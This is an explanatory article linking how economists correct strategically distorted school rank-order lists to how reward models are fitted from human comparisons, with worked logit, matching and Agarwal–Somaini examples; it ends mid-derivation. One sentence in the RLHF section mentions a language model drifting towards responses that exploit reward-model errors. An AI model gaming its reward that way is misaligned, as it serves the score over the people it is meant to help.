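# Recovering true preferences from constrained choices: what the correction of strategic school rankings offers to learning human values from restricted feedback

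## How does a collection procedure come between a choice and the preference behind it?

Preference estimation is the attempt to work out what people want from the choices they make. Economists do this with rank-order lists, the ordered lists of schools or programmes that pupils submit to centralised admissions systems, which then assign all the applicants at once. AI developers do it with comparisons, in which a person reads two answers written by a language model and picks one. The developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, which scores the system's outputs and guides its further training. In both cases, the choice depends on the collection procedure as well as the preference. The admissions office sets the length of the list and how much ranking a school first counts towards admission, and the developer decides which two answers the person compares.

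Suppose an applicant likes one school best but leaves it off her list because she knows from last year's results that her marks are well below what it requires. Anyone who reads the list literally will wrongly conclude that the first school on it is her favourite and that she likes the missing school less than every school she named. Such mistakes also matter for policy. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025), a handbook survey of the field, points out that an analyst who misunderstands why disadvantaged pupils do not rank selective schools may misjudge what those pupils want and which measures would widen their opportunities.

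A labeller, a person who compares or rates AI outputs, might see two answers to a question about a medicine that both give the wrong dose, and pick the one that advises the reader to check with a pharmacist. Her choice is honest and correct as a comparison, but it is no evidence that the answer is good, or that she would prefer it to an accurate answer she wasn't shown. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) warns that the "chosen" answer in such data is often better only than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer in the comparison is wrong. Lambert adds that a model can still learn from the pair, provided the labeller compared the answers well.

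### Choosing from a limited set

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices that people make under limits. The theory of revealed preference, which *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) traces to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, states the rationality conditions under which this inference is valid. Krishnamurthy (2025) describes the standard case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. A shopper with a fixed budget faces a list of prices and buys the bundle of goods with the highest utility she can afford. If she could have afforded another bundle, she values the one she bought at least as highly. If the other bundle was too expensive, we can't tell from her purchase which she prefers. By Afriat's theorem, some increasing utility function fits a finite record of prices and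 purchases exactly when the comparisons in the record never form a cycle that contains a strict preference. Even then, many utility functions fit, because any increasing transformation of a utility function produces the same choices.

The test works only if the economist knows the budget. The school missing from the applicant's list is like a bundle that a consumer could not afford, but the list does not show that the school was out of reach.

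Real people are also less consistent than the shopper, and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A random utility model, the framework that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, allows for this by splitting the utility of each option j into two parts:

U_j = V_j + ε_j

V_j is the part that the analyst ties to things he or she can measure, such as the distance to a school or its exam results. The noise term ε_j covers everything else that moves the person. The person picks the option with the highest total from the option set S, the alternatives actually open to him or her. To get from here to probabilities, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the noise. The usual assumption is that each ε_j is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, under which a draw falls below a value e with probability exp(−exp(−e)). Now hold the noise of option j at some value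 e. A rival k loses to j whenever its own noise falls below e + V_j − V_k, so its chance of losing is exp(−exp(−(e + V_j − V_k))). Multiplying these chances over all the rivals and averaging over e leaves the logit formula:

P(j is chosen from S) = exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k), with the sum running over every k in S.

With only two options in the set, the formula reduces to

P(1 is chosen over 2) = exp(V_1) / (exp(V_1) + exp(V_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_1 − V_2))).

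Statisticians know this expression as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In its original form, each item i has a positive strength p_i and beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing p_i as exp(r_i) gives the line above, with the score r replacing V. It is also the standard model for fitting a reward model to human comparisons. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, states that the Bradley–Terry reward model is a binary logit and traces it back to McFadden. An econometrician who estimates the demand for schools and an engineer who fits a reward model are therefore maximising likelihoods of the same family, though the engineer's option sets have only two members.

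Three features of the formula affect what people can learn from restricted choices. The first is that only differences in V affect the probabilities. A labeller picks an answer with score 5 over an answer with score 4 about 73% of the time, and picks −5 over −6 exactly as often. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this as a limit on identification, meaning a limit on what unlimited data of a given kind could determine. Their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its main title with Lambert's book, states that pairwise comparisons identify only differences in reward. Comparing the two wrong doses can reveal the gap between their scores, but the reward model has to learn from other comparisons how far both fall below a correct answer.

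The formula also depends on the option set, which appears in its denominator. If three schools have the values V_A = 3, V_B = 2 and V_C = 0 and all are open, the formula puts school B first for about 26% of applicants. If school A is out of reach and they choose between B and C, the figure is 88%. An analyst who observes the 88% and assumes that everyone chose from all three schools can explain why nobody picked A, under the model, only by concluding that A is very unattractive. The estimate of V_A then falls without limit as the fitting proceeds. If only some applicants leave A out, the estimate is finite but too low. With the correct option set in the denominator, those applicants would not affect the estimate of V_A.

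The last feature is a strong assumption. Under the logit formula, the odds of choosing option j over option k are exp(V_j − V_k), whatever else the set contains. This property, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, often fails. If a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, adding an otherwise identical blue bus should hardly change the chance that they go by bus, but the formula raises it from one half to two thirds. The *Conclusion* of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences lists such failures among the field's practical problems.

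### Three pupils and three schools

In the cases so far, the person has at least picked the best available option. A mechanism, the rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome, can give people a reason to report something other than what they prefer. An example from Che and colleagues, with three pupils and three schools with one place each, shows how. Each school ranks the pupils by priority, which the authorities set in advance using criteria such as exam marks, distance from home or having a sibling at the school. The priorities are public rules, so only the pupils' preferences are unknown.

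| Place in order | Pupil 1 prefers | Pupil 2 prefers | Pupil 3 prefers | Priority at A | Priority at B | Priority at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | A | A | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 | Pupil 1 |
| Second | A | B | B | Pupil 3 | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 |
| Third | C | C | C | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 | Pupil 3 |

Under Immediate Acceptance, the rule that Boston used until it switched to Deferred Acceptance, each round's admissions are final. If everyone reports truthfully, pupil 1 applies to B in the first round and gets the place, while pupils 2 and 3 both apply to A, which admits pupil 3 on priority. Pupil 2 applies to B in the second round, but it is already full, even though she has the highest priority there. She ends up at C, her third and last choice. If she had hidden her preference for A and listed B first, she would have beaten pupil 1 to the place at B, her second choice.

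Because of her false report, pupil 1 now loses B, finds A already full, and drops to C. If he sees this coming, he will list A first, where he has the highest priority, and pupil 3 will end up at C instead. No pupil can then gain by changing a list. An analyst who looks at the record sees two of the three pupils at the school they ranked first, and concludes that pupil 1 prefers A to B and pupil 2 prefers B to A. Both conclusions are the reverse of the truth. According to Che and colleagues, officials have often made this mistake, taking a high share of pupils at their top-listed school as a sign of satisfaction.

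Deferred Acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, differs only in that a school holds a place for a pupil provisionally and gives it to a later applicant with higher priority. With truthful lists again, pupil 1 applies to B, and pupils 2 and 3 apply to A, which holds pupil 3 and rejects pupil 2. Pupil 2 then applies to B, which this time takes her and releases pupil 1, who has lower priority there. Pupil 1 applies to A, which takes him and releases pupil 3. Pupil 3 tries B without success and ends at C, while pupil 1 stays at A and pupil 2 at B.

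Pupil 2 loses nothing here by ranking A first, because B's offer to pupil 1 was still provisional when she applied there. No other list would get her a better school. She cannot get into A, because pupil 3 applies there in the first round and has priority over her, and wherever she puts A, she gets whichever of B and C she ranks higher. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof when nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Deferred Acceptance has this property for applicants who can rank every option at no cost, but Immediate Acceptance does not. In laboratory experiments, subjects misreport far more often under Immediate Acceptance.

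### How comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the corresponding procedure for AI systems. The developer usually begins with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from written demonstrations, gives it a prompt x, and samples two or more responses. A labeller says which is better, sometimes on a scale with as many as eight steps, which developers commonly reduce to a win or loss before training. The developer then fits the reward model, which is typically a copy of a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number r(x, y) for response y. Fitting minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the two-option logit formula from above. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the original language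 model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the old one. As Liu and colleagues explain, without the penalty the model may drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model and are no better for the people it serves.

A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, so it relates choices to preferences in the same way. Either version is a mechanism in the sense used for schools, with labellers' picks as input and a trained model as output. But while pupils choose from schools that exist independently of the admissions office, labellers choose between responses that the developer sampled. Lambert reports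 that these are preferably sampled from a close relative of the model in training, because such data has proved more useful. The options are therefore largely responses the model was already likely to write. How much a reward model can learn from them is a separate problem.

### Four distortions

Pupil 2's false list shows how Immediate Acceptance can reward misreporting. The other problem with school data remains under Deferred Acceptance, and the same three pupils can illustrate it.

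An applicant may leave out a school she cannot get into. Pupil 2 has no chance at A, and if she knows this, she can submit the list B, C and still get B. Strategy-proofness guarantees only that she gains nothing by leaving A out, so truth-telling is one of several best replies. An applicant who finds it tedious to rank schools, or who would rather avoid a certain rejection, has some reason to choose another. As with the applicant at the beginning, the analyst then sees a list that lacks her favourite school, even though she had no incentive to falsify it.

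A cap on the length of the list does more damage, because it can leave a pupil worse off for ranking truthfully. Suppose each pupil can rank at most two schools. If pupil 3 truthfully lists A and B, both reject him and he has no school, while the place at C stays empty. If he lists A and C, he gets C. He therefore has good reason to leave out B, even though he prefers it to C, so Deferred Acceptance is no longer strategy-proof under a cap.

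Much applied work interprets such lists by assuming weak truth-telling, which means that applicants list schools in their true order of preference and prefer every listed school to every unlisted one. Under this assumption, pupil 3's capped list implies that he prefers C to B, and pupil 2's short list ranks A, her favourite, below every school she listed. Both inferences are wrong, even though the assumption is weaker than requiring applicants to rank every school.

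Human feedback adds a distortion with no close parallel in school choice, because the labeller can lack any stake in the result. A pupil will spend years at the assigned school, whereas a contractor who compares answers all day may never use the finished model, and one more comparison hardly changes it. Strategy-proofness does not solve this problem. It requires only that nobody can do better than by reporting truthfully, which is true when every report leaves the labeller equally well off, even though the labeller then loses nothing by clicking at random. Rawat makes the general point that developers elicit feedback through a mechanism rather than passively observing it, and that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Lambert leaves open whether the choices of professional labellers, who work from detailed instructions, express those instructions or the labellers'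 own values.

Strategic answers can reverse a preference, as Pupil 2's list did with A and B, whereas random clicking pulls every comparison towards an even split. Suppose one answer's true reward is 2 points higher than another's, so attentive labellers pick it 88% of the time, but three in ten labellers choose at random. The observed share then drops to about 77%, which the logit formula converts into a reward gap of roughly 1.2. Nobody can tell from the percentage alone whether the labellers saw little difference between the answers or chose carelessly.

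## Why do applicants submit rankings that differ from their preferences?

To show that a rank-order list misstates an applicant's preferences, researchers need evidence of those preferences from another source. In laboratory experiments, they create the preferences by paying subjects more for being assigned to some schools than to others. In real admissions, they survey applicants, look for sudden changes in rankings where only the rules change, or find pairs of options where one is plainly better.

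### Rules that reward a false first choice

Chen and Sönmez (2006) began the laboratory work on this question in *School choice*. In each session, 36 students at the University of Michigan competed for 36 places at seven schools, two of which had three places each. A subject earned $16 for a place at her best school, $13 at her second best, and down to $2 at her worst. She knew her own payments but nobody else's, and she had priority at one "district" school. She submitted a single ranking of schools, without practice.

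In Chen and Sönmez's main treatment, most subjects received their highest payment for a place at one of the two small schools. Only 13.9% of subjects ranked truthfully under Immediate Acceptance, against 72.2% under Deferred Acceptance. When payments were drawn at random, so that fewer subjects wanted the same places, the figures were 27.8% and 55.6%. Part of the gap may come from how Chen and Sönmez counted truthful rankings. Under Immediate Acceptance, the whole list had to match the payments unless the subject's favourite was the district school, while under Deferred Acceptance the list had to match only down to the district school, because a subject was sure of a place there and lower entries could not affect her. But subjects also misreported where the rules gave them most reason to. Those whose favourite was a small school were less likely to be truthful under Immediate Acceptance,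 and Chen and Sönmez found no such effect under Deferred Acceptance.

Across both treatments, 70.8% of the subjects under Immediate Acceptance got the school they had listed first, but only 28.5% got the school that paid them most. An official with only the submitted lists would have seen only the higher figure.

These percentages depend on more than the choice of rule. *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, another experimental paper, describes a symmetric setting in which truth-telling can be an equilibrium even under Immediate Acceptance. What subjects know about one another also matters. Chen and Sönmez also tested Top Trading Cycles, a strategy-proof rule under which pupils in effect exchange their priorities, and found less truth-telling than under Deferred Acceptance. Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, found the opposite order when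 subjects knew one another's payments.

An experimenter knows which schools the subjects should prefer, but the $14 difference in payment between the best and worst school is a small stake compared with years of a child's education. Real families also get advice on how to rank schools. Chen and Sönmez quote the placement centre in Minneapolis, which told parents to list their true favourite first and "realistic" schools after it, and a newspaper in St. Petersburg, Florida, which told parents to be realistic about their first choice too.

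Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, looked for strategic rankings among families in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which used a version of Immediate Acceptance with lists of up to three programmes. Each child had priority at the two schools nearest home. Most schools either turned away everyone who had not ranked them first or turned away nobody, so priority at a popular school helped only families who ranked it first. Families who live almost equally far from a school should like it about equally, even if it is the second nearest for some and the third nearest for others. If they all rank honestly, the share who put it first will fall smoothly with distance, with no jump at the point where priority ends.

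In data on 2,128 pupils, Agarwal and Somaini found that the chance of a pupil ranking a school first dropped by 5.75 percentage points at the boundary where priority changes. The drop was 7.27 points at competitive schools and a statistically insignificant 2.06 points at the others. They repeated the test at the line between the nearest and second-nearest school, where priority does not change, and found a difference of 0.07 points. Pupils who paid for their school lunch faced stiffer competition than those who qualified for free or cheaper lunches, and their drop at competitive schools was larger (11.07 points, compared with 1.47).

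The 5.75-point jump shows that some families respond to the rules, but it does not measure how many misreport. A family whose favourite is a school where it has priority lists that school first whether or not it is being strategic. The jump also does not show which families respond, what they would have listed otherwise, or whether they judged their chances correctly. Parents who like a school might also choose homes just inside its boundary, which would produce a jump without any strategic ranking. Agarwal and Somaini saw no sign of this in house prices or in the number of families on either side of the boundary, though they leave a full analysis to later work.

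Families can respond only to rules they know about. Agarwal and Somaini contrast Cambridge, which published its procedure, with Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina, which did not make its procedure clear. Hastings, Kane and Staiger found that the average quality of the schools Charlotte-Mecklenburg families ranked did not change in the year the district redrew its neighbourhood boundaries.

### Caps on the list

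Deferred Acceptance removes the reward for a false first choice, but many authorities that use it limit the length of the list. Pupils in Paris can rank up to eight high schools, and according to Che and colleagues a district there typically has between 10 and 17. New York City has let families rank 12 programmes out of about 500.

Haeringer and Klijn (2008), in *Constrained School Choice*, analyse how such a cap affects incentives. When the cap is smaller than the number of schools, a pupil generally has no dominant strategy, meaning no list that is best whatever the others submit. She has to choose which schools to list, and the best choice depends on which of them would reject her.

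Take a pupil who prefers schools a, b, c and d in that order and may list three. Suppose the schools are worth 10, 8, 5 and 2 points to her, having no school is worth nothing, and her chances of admission are 30% at a, 5% at b, 50% at c and 100% at d, each independent of the others. Her three favourites in true order give her an expected

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 8 + 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 5 ≈ 4.9 points,

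and leave her without a school a third of the time. If she submits (a, c, d), she expects

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 2 = 5.45 points,

and she always gets a place. No other list of three does better. If her chance at b were 60%, however, (a, b, c) would be the best list, worth about 7.1 points.

The cap still gives her no reason to put the schools she lists in the wrong order. Haeringer and Klijn prove that, under Deferred Acceptance, a pupil never does worse by rearranging the schools on her list into her true order. They first consider a pupil whose true preferences are exactly the rearranged list. She could not get a school higher on that list by submitting the same schools in another order, because Deferred Acceptance is strategy-proof. The real pupil ranks these schools the same way, so she could not do better either. The list (a, c, d) therefore shows her true order for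 those three schools. An analyst would be wrong only to conclude that she likes b less than d.

An experiment in *Constrained School Choice* (Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn, 2010) supports this account. When the experimenters capped the length of the lists, more subjects manipulated them, mostly by including a safe school. Lifting a cap may not restore the missing schools, though. Haeringer and Klijn show that if no pupil can gain by changing only her own list under a tight cap, the same is true of those lists under a looser one.

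### Favourites out of reach

Surveys suggest that many applicants submit lists that differ from their preferences even when they have slots to spare. In Chile, Larroucau and Rios found that 90% of college applicants listed fewer programmes than the rules allowed, but only 43% said they had ranked their true first choice. These results weaken an argument analysts sometimes make for taking lists at face value, which is that most applicants have spare slots and so did not have to drop any school to make room for another.

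Che and colleagues, who report these figures, also describe two other surveys. In Mexico City, Chen and Pereyra compared pupils' survey answers with their applications to high schools. One in five of those who named a selective school as their favourite did not list it first, and fewer than 3% of this group used all 20 slots. In Denmark, Chrisander and Bjerre-Nielsen asked college applicants whether they would change their list if they could get into any programme. A fifth said yes, and 60% of these (about 12% of everyone surveyed) had left out the programme they most wanted. Only 2% of applicants used all eight slots.

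Applicants probably submit rankings that differ from their preferences because many of these systems admit by exam score, and an applicant who knows her score and last year's cutoffs can tell that some programmes will reject her. If every applicant has some chance at every school, a full truthful list is the only equilibrium under Deferred Acceptance. Lists are therefore more likely to reflect true preferences where a lottery settles priority than where applicants know their scores in advance.

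Survey answers are also self-reports, and respondents gain nothing by thinking hard about them. When the survey and the application disagree, the researcher has to assume that the survey is closer to the truth. Some applicants may have changed their minds between the two, and others may name a famous university as their dream without wanting to move to its city. The Danish question avoids some of these problems because it concerns the same person's actual list, but the answer about unlimited admission is still hypothetical. None of the three surveys proves why an applicant left a programme out. Chen and Pereyra offer evidence, which Che and colleagues call suggestive, that pupils thought their chances were close to zero.

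Kamada, Kojima and Matsushita (2025), in *The Walras-Bowley Lecture*, reached a similar explanation without surveying families. They studied daycare applications in two places: Bunkyo, a ward of Tokyo, where families can rank up to five daycares, and the city of Koriyama, where they can rank up to ten. They fitted sixteen models, combining four assumptions about how families make their lists with four descriptions of their tastes. In the best-fitting model, families guess the cutoffs optimistically and leave out any daycare they still believe is out of reach. This explanation fits the lists better than the alternatives tested, including truth-telling, but the fit does not show that families reasoned this way.

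### Misreports that gain nothing

Some applicants go further and misreport in ways that could only harm their assignment. The clearest evidence comes from programmes that offer the same place on two sets of terms. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment* uses data from Israel's match for graduate study in psychology, where some departments offer the same track with and without funding. Every applicant should prefer the funded version, so a researcher can spot a false list without knowing the applicant's other preferences. Che and colleagues report that 19% of applicants either ranked an unfunded place above the funded version or left the funded version out.

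Shorrer and Sóvágó found the same kind of mistake in Hungarian college admissions, but most of the mistakes made no difference to the outcome, for instance because the applicant would not have qualified for the funded place anyway. In a 2017 version of their paper, they estimated that between 12% and 19% of the mistakes hurt the applicant, with an average loss of $3,000 to $3,500 in those cases. In the Israeli data, between 2% and 8% of the mistakes were harmful.

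These paired options give the strongest field evidence of misreporting, because the researcher does not have to trust a survey or a model of beliefs. But they reveal only one kind of error. An applicant who ranks the funded place above the unfunded one may still have left out her favourite department, and we cannot infer from a mistake about funding whether she prefers one department to another. For the match that places new doctors in American hospitals, researchers have to rely on what applicants report. Rees-Jones found that 17% of those surveyed said they had misrepresented their preferences. That figure may be too low if applicants were reluctant to admit it, or too high if some counted sensible second thoughts about a hospital as misrepresentation.

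One explanation is that applicants do not understand strategy-proofness and think they must not waste a high rank. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, propose another, in which the applicant understands the rules perfectly. She compares the school she gets with what she expected, and a disappointment hurts her more than an equally large pleasant surprise pleases her. Since her own list shapes her expectations, she can protect herself from disappointment by not applying to a school that may reject her.

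Suppose she is certain of her district school x and has a chance p of admission to a popular school y, which is worth d points more to her. Listing y first raises the expected value of her school by pd. With probability p she gets y, and compares it with the x she had expected with probability 1 − p, which gives her a feeling of gain worth η(1 − p)d. With probability 1 − p she gets x, and compares it with the y she had expected with probability p, which costs her ηλpd. Here η is the weight she puts on such comparisons, and λ, which is greater than 1, is how much more losses count than gains. Adding everything up and writing Λ for η(λ − 1), she gains by listing y

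pd − Λp(1 − p)d = pd[1 − Λ(1 − p)].

This is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/Λ. If Λ is 2, she leaves out y, the school she prefers, when her chance of getting in is below one half. If Λ is 1 or less, she always lists y.

The model can explain the finding, in several countries, that weaker applicants and those who face stronger competition misreport more, but so can the simpler idea that they are careless about schools they are unlikely to enter. Another of the model's predictions separates the two explanations better. If a loss-averse applicant lists a school ahead of others that she likes more, those others should appear further down in reverse order of preference. For example, someone who prefers a, b, c and d in that order but lists c first would then place b above a. Meisner and von Wangenheim report that the most common misreports in an experiment Li published in 2017 follow this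 pattern. They think that confusion and loss aversion both play a part, and they acknowledge that laboratory tests of this type of loss aversion have had mixed results. Haeringer and Klijn's argument assumes a pupil who cares only about where she ends up, so if Meisner and von Wangenheim are right, even the order of the listed schools can be false.

### What weak truth-telling gets wrong

Analysts who assume weak truth-telling take the order of an applicant's list as her true order, rank every unlisted school below the listed ones, and treat the length of the list as unrelated to her preferences. Che and colleagues object that this assumption lacks a solid theoretical foundation. If an applicant leaves out schools she has no hope of getting into, or stops listing schools once she is sure of a place, the length of her list depends on both her preferences and her chances of admission.

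The attraction is a simple likelihood. Suppose a pupil faces schools a, b, c and d and submits the list (b, a). With the logit model from the previous section, the probability of this list, given that she ranks two schools, is

P(b, a) = [exp(V_b) / (exp(V_a) + exp(V_b) + exp(V_c) + exp(V_d))] × [exp(V_a) / (exp(V_a) + exp(V_c) + exp(V_d))].

The first factor is the probability that b is the best of the four schools, and the second is the probability that a is the best of the remaining three. We can multiply them because, under the logit assumptions, knowing that b came first does not change the odds among the others. Economists call this model the rank-ordered logit.

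Now suppose her real favourite is c, and she left it out because her exam score is far too low. The term exp(V_c) does not belong in either denominator. It turns the first factor into the probability that b beats c, among others, and the second into the probability that a beats c, although she likes c more than both. If she ranked the schools within her reach honestly, the correct expression leaves c out:

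[exp(V_b) / (exp(V_a) + exp(V_b) + exp(V_d))] × [exp(V_a) / (exp(V_a) + exp(V_d))].

With V_c = 2, V_b = 1 and V_a = V_d = 0, the correct probability is about 29%, whereas the weak truth-telling formula gives 2.4%. As in the three-school example in the previous section, fitting the wrong formula makes the estimate for c, the school missing from her list, too low. Longer lists make the error worse, because each added school brings another factor with exp(V_c) in its denominator. A pupil who ranks six schools within her reach therefore counts as stronger evidence against c than one who ranks two.

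The error also varies with pupils' scores. Pupils with low scores have the most reason to leave out selective schools, while those with high scores can list them without fear of rejection. An analyst who fits the model separately to each group will conclude that pupils with low scores want selective schools less, even if both groups want them equally.

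## How are preferences recovered from applicants who weigh their chances?

Analysts who assume weak truth-telling misjudge the schools that applicants leave out, because they don't account for applicants' chances of admission. Agarwal and Somaini built a method that includes these chances. They assume that each family has beliefs about its chances of admission under each possible list, and submits the list with the highest expected utility. An analyst who knows those beliefs can infer which utilities would make the submitted list the best choice. According to Che and colleagues, this is now the dominant way to estimate preferences where the rules reward strategic ranking.

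### A list as a choice among lotteries

Suppose an applicant can list two of three schools. School a is worth 10 points to her, b is worth 8, c is worth 4, and having no school is worth nothing. Her chances of admission are 10% at a, 30% at b and 100% at c, each independent of the others, and she gets the first school on her list that admits her. Each list then amounts to a lottery ticket:

| List | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Chance of no school | Expected utility |
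|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.63 | 3.16 |
| (a, c) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 4.6 |
| (b, c) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 5.2 |

None of the shorter or reordered lists does better, so she submits (b, c) and leaves out her favourite school.

An analyst who assumes weak truth-telling will conclude that a is the school she likes least. Agarwal and Somaini instead compare her list with every other list she could have submitted. Write u for her utilities and L_R for the probabilities in the row for list R. Then R is her best list only if

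u · (L_R − L_R') ≥ 0 for every alternative list R',

where the dot is an instruction to multiply each school's utility by the difference in its probability and add up the results. For (b, c) against (a, c), this gives

0.3u_b + 0.7u_c ≥ 0.1u_a + 0.9u_c, or u_a ≤ 3u_b − 2u_c.

With b at 8 and c at 4, the analyst learns from this comparison only that a is worth at most 16. School a may be the applicant's favourite, as it is here, or she may detest it. The other comparisons show that she likes b at least as much as c, and c at least as much as having no school, but they set looser limits on the value of a. The correction removes a false conclusion about a but reveals very little about how much she likes it. To learn more, the analyst needs other applicants with better chances at a.

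Each possible list corresponds to a region of utilities. Together the regions cover every combination of utilities, and they overlap only at their edges. The probability of observing a given list is therefore the share of applicants whose utilities fall in its region, so an analyst can estimate the distribution of preferences from the lists.

### Estimating the chances

In the example, the analyst knew the applicant's chances. In Cambridge, an applicant's chances depended on a tie-breaking lottery and on the lists everybody else submitted. With 13 schools and up to three slots, a pupil could submit 1,885 different lists. Agarwal and Somaini had data on about 2,100 pupils, far too few to estimate the chances by counting how often each list led to each school.

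They solved this problem by rewriting the assignment rule in terms of scores and cutoffs. A Cambridge pupil's score at a school is

[3 − rank + (t + ν)/4] / 3.

Here rank is the school's position on her list, and ν is her lottery number, between 0 and 1. The priority term t is 0 if she has no priority, 1 if she lives nearby, 2 if she has a sibling at the school and 3 if both apply. Ranking the school first gives her a score between 2/3 and 1, and ranking it second gives her one between 1/3 and 2/3, so neither her lottery number nor her priority can make up for a lower rank. She gets the highest-ranked school on her list whose cutoff she meets. Immediate Acceptance is thus a cutoff rule, like Deferred Acceptance, except that her list affects her score. The method works for both, but not for Top Trading Cycles.

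To estimate applicants' chances, Agarwal and Somaini simulated a year of applicants by drawing at random from the real ones, with replacement, so some pupils appeared several times and others not at all. Each pupil kept their list and priorities but received a new lottery number. They ran the assignment, recorded the cutoffs, and repeated this 1,000 times. They could then calculate how often a pupil with any given list and priorities would have been assigned to each school. They could use the same simulated cutoffs for all 1,885 lists, because one pupil among several hundred barely changes a cutoff.

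The chances of admission differed sharply between groups. At Graham & Parks, the most popular school, a pupil who paid full price for school lunches had a 22% chance if she ranked it first and practically none if she ranked it second. Pupils who qualified for free or cheaper lunches competed for separate places, and had an 82% chance if they ranked it first and 71% if they ranked it second.

### From chances to utilities

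For the second step, Agarwal and Somaini use a random utility model in which pupil i's utility from school j is

u_ij = V_ij − d_ij + ε_ij.

V_ij depends on the school and on pupil characteristics such as home language and lunch status, and d_ij is the distance by road. Each mile lowers utility by 1, so the analyst can read every utility as a number of miles the family would travel. The noise terms are normally distributed and may be correlated across schools, so the model does not impose the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the probability of a list no longer has a simple formula, as it would in a logit model.

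Agarwal and Somaini avoid calculating that probability by using a Gibbs sampler, which fills in the unobserved utilities by repeated random draws. The sampler starts with a set of utilities for each pupil that would make her list the best one she could submit. It treats these utilities as data and draws plausible values for the parameters of V and for the spread and correlation of the noise, much as in a regression. It then redraws each pupil's utilities, one school at a time, from the normal distribution that the new parameters imply, restricted to the range where her list remains the best.

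In the example, with b at 8 and c at 4, the new value for a can be anything up to 16. With a at 10 and b at 8, the new value for c must lie between about 1.1 and 7. The sampler repeats these steps until the parameter draws settle into a stable distribution. The average of that distribution is the estimate, and in large samples it is equivalent to the maximum likelihood estimate.

### Favourites in Cambridge

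Assuming that families judged their chances accurately and chose their best list, Agarwal and Somaini estimate that 83% of pupils got the school they listed first but only 72% got the school they liked best. Among pupils who paid for lunch, the figures were 79% and 65%. Graham & Parks was the favourite of about 25% of all pupils, but only 14% listed it first.

If the lists are taken at face value, pupils who paid for lunch valued Graham & Parks at 1.29 miles more than the average school. The correction raises this estimate to 1.93 miles. For pupils with free or cheaper lunches, it lowers the estimate from 0.40 to −0.20 miles, though with a standard error of 0.33. These pupils had a good chance of getting in, so in the model, their low number of applications reflects dislike of the school.

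The estimates are less convincing where they depend on the second and third slots. If the lists were truthful, about half the pupils preferred five or more schools to ending the process without a place, but if the lists were optimal, about half preferred two at most. The estimates differ partly because some families used their second or third slot on a school where they had almost no chance. A family that weighed its chances carefully would do this only if it did not want the easier schools. But over 80% of pupils got the school they listed first, so the later slots rarely mattered and many families may have given them little thought.

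### What families believe about their chances

Agarwal and Somaini also used the estimated utilities to compare Cambridge's rule with Deferred Acceptance. The case for Immediate Acceptance is that it responds to how strongly people feel. Under Deferred Acceptance, two pupils with equal priority who both prefer a to b have the same claim to a, even if one hardly cares and the other cares a great deal. Under Immediate Acceptance, the pupil who hardly cares may give up on a to be surer of b, leaving the place at a to the other.

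Whether this happens depends on what families believe about their chances, so Agarwal and Somaini repeated the comparison under several assumptions. They assumed in turn that families had accurate beliefs, that they expected the same chances as the previous year, and that they knew the average chances but ignored their own priority and lunch status. They also fitted a mixture in which some families were naive and ranked truthfully while the rest had accurate beliefs, and estimated that about a third were naive.

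| Assumption about families | Average advantage of Cambridge's rule over Deferred Acceptance (miles) | Pupils better off under Cambridge's rule | Pupils better off under Deferred Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful lists | −0.065 | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Accurate beliefs | 0.078 | 51.5% | 17.3% |
| Last year's chances | 0.032 | 43.5% | 25.0% |
| Average chances | 0.035 | 42.8% | 25.2% |
| Mixture, naive pupils | 0.024 | 47.1% | 22.5% |
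| Mixture, other pupils | 0.094 | 56.7% | 12.8% |

Cambridge's rule has an average advantage of only about 0.08 miles when families have accurate beliefs. Agarwal and Somaini report that the difference is smaller if beliefs are biased and reverses if families report truthfully. Even with truthful lists, more pupils do better under Cambridge's rule, but the average reverses because those who do worse lose more. Che and colleagues warn that distance is a poor unit for adding up gains and losses across families, since a mile may matter more to some than to others. Counting winners and losers avoids this problem and favours Cambridge's rule in every case.

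Naive families do surprisingly well in the mixture. Because they list a popular favourite first while others avoid it, 78.4% of them get their true favourite, compared with 76.2% of the rest. They do worse when the favourite rejects them, and only 6.5% get their second choice, compared with 12.3% of the rest.

Wrong assumptions about beliefs can also bring back the error that the method is meant to correct. Suppose the applicant in the two-slot example is mistaken about a, and her real chance there is 50%. She still submits (b, c), because she thinks the chance is 10%. An analyst who assumes that her beliefs are accurate will infer that

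0.3u_b + 0.7u_c ≥ 0.5u_a + 0.5u_c, or u_a ≤ 0.6u_b + 0.4u_c.

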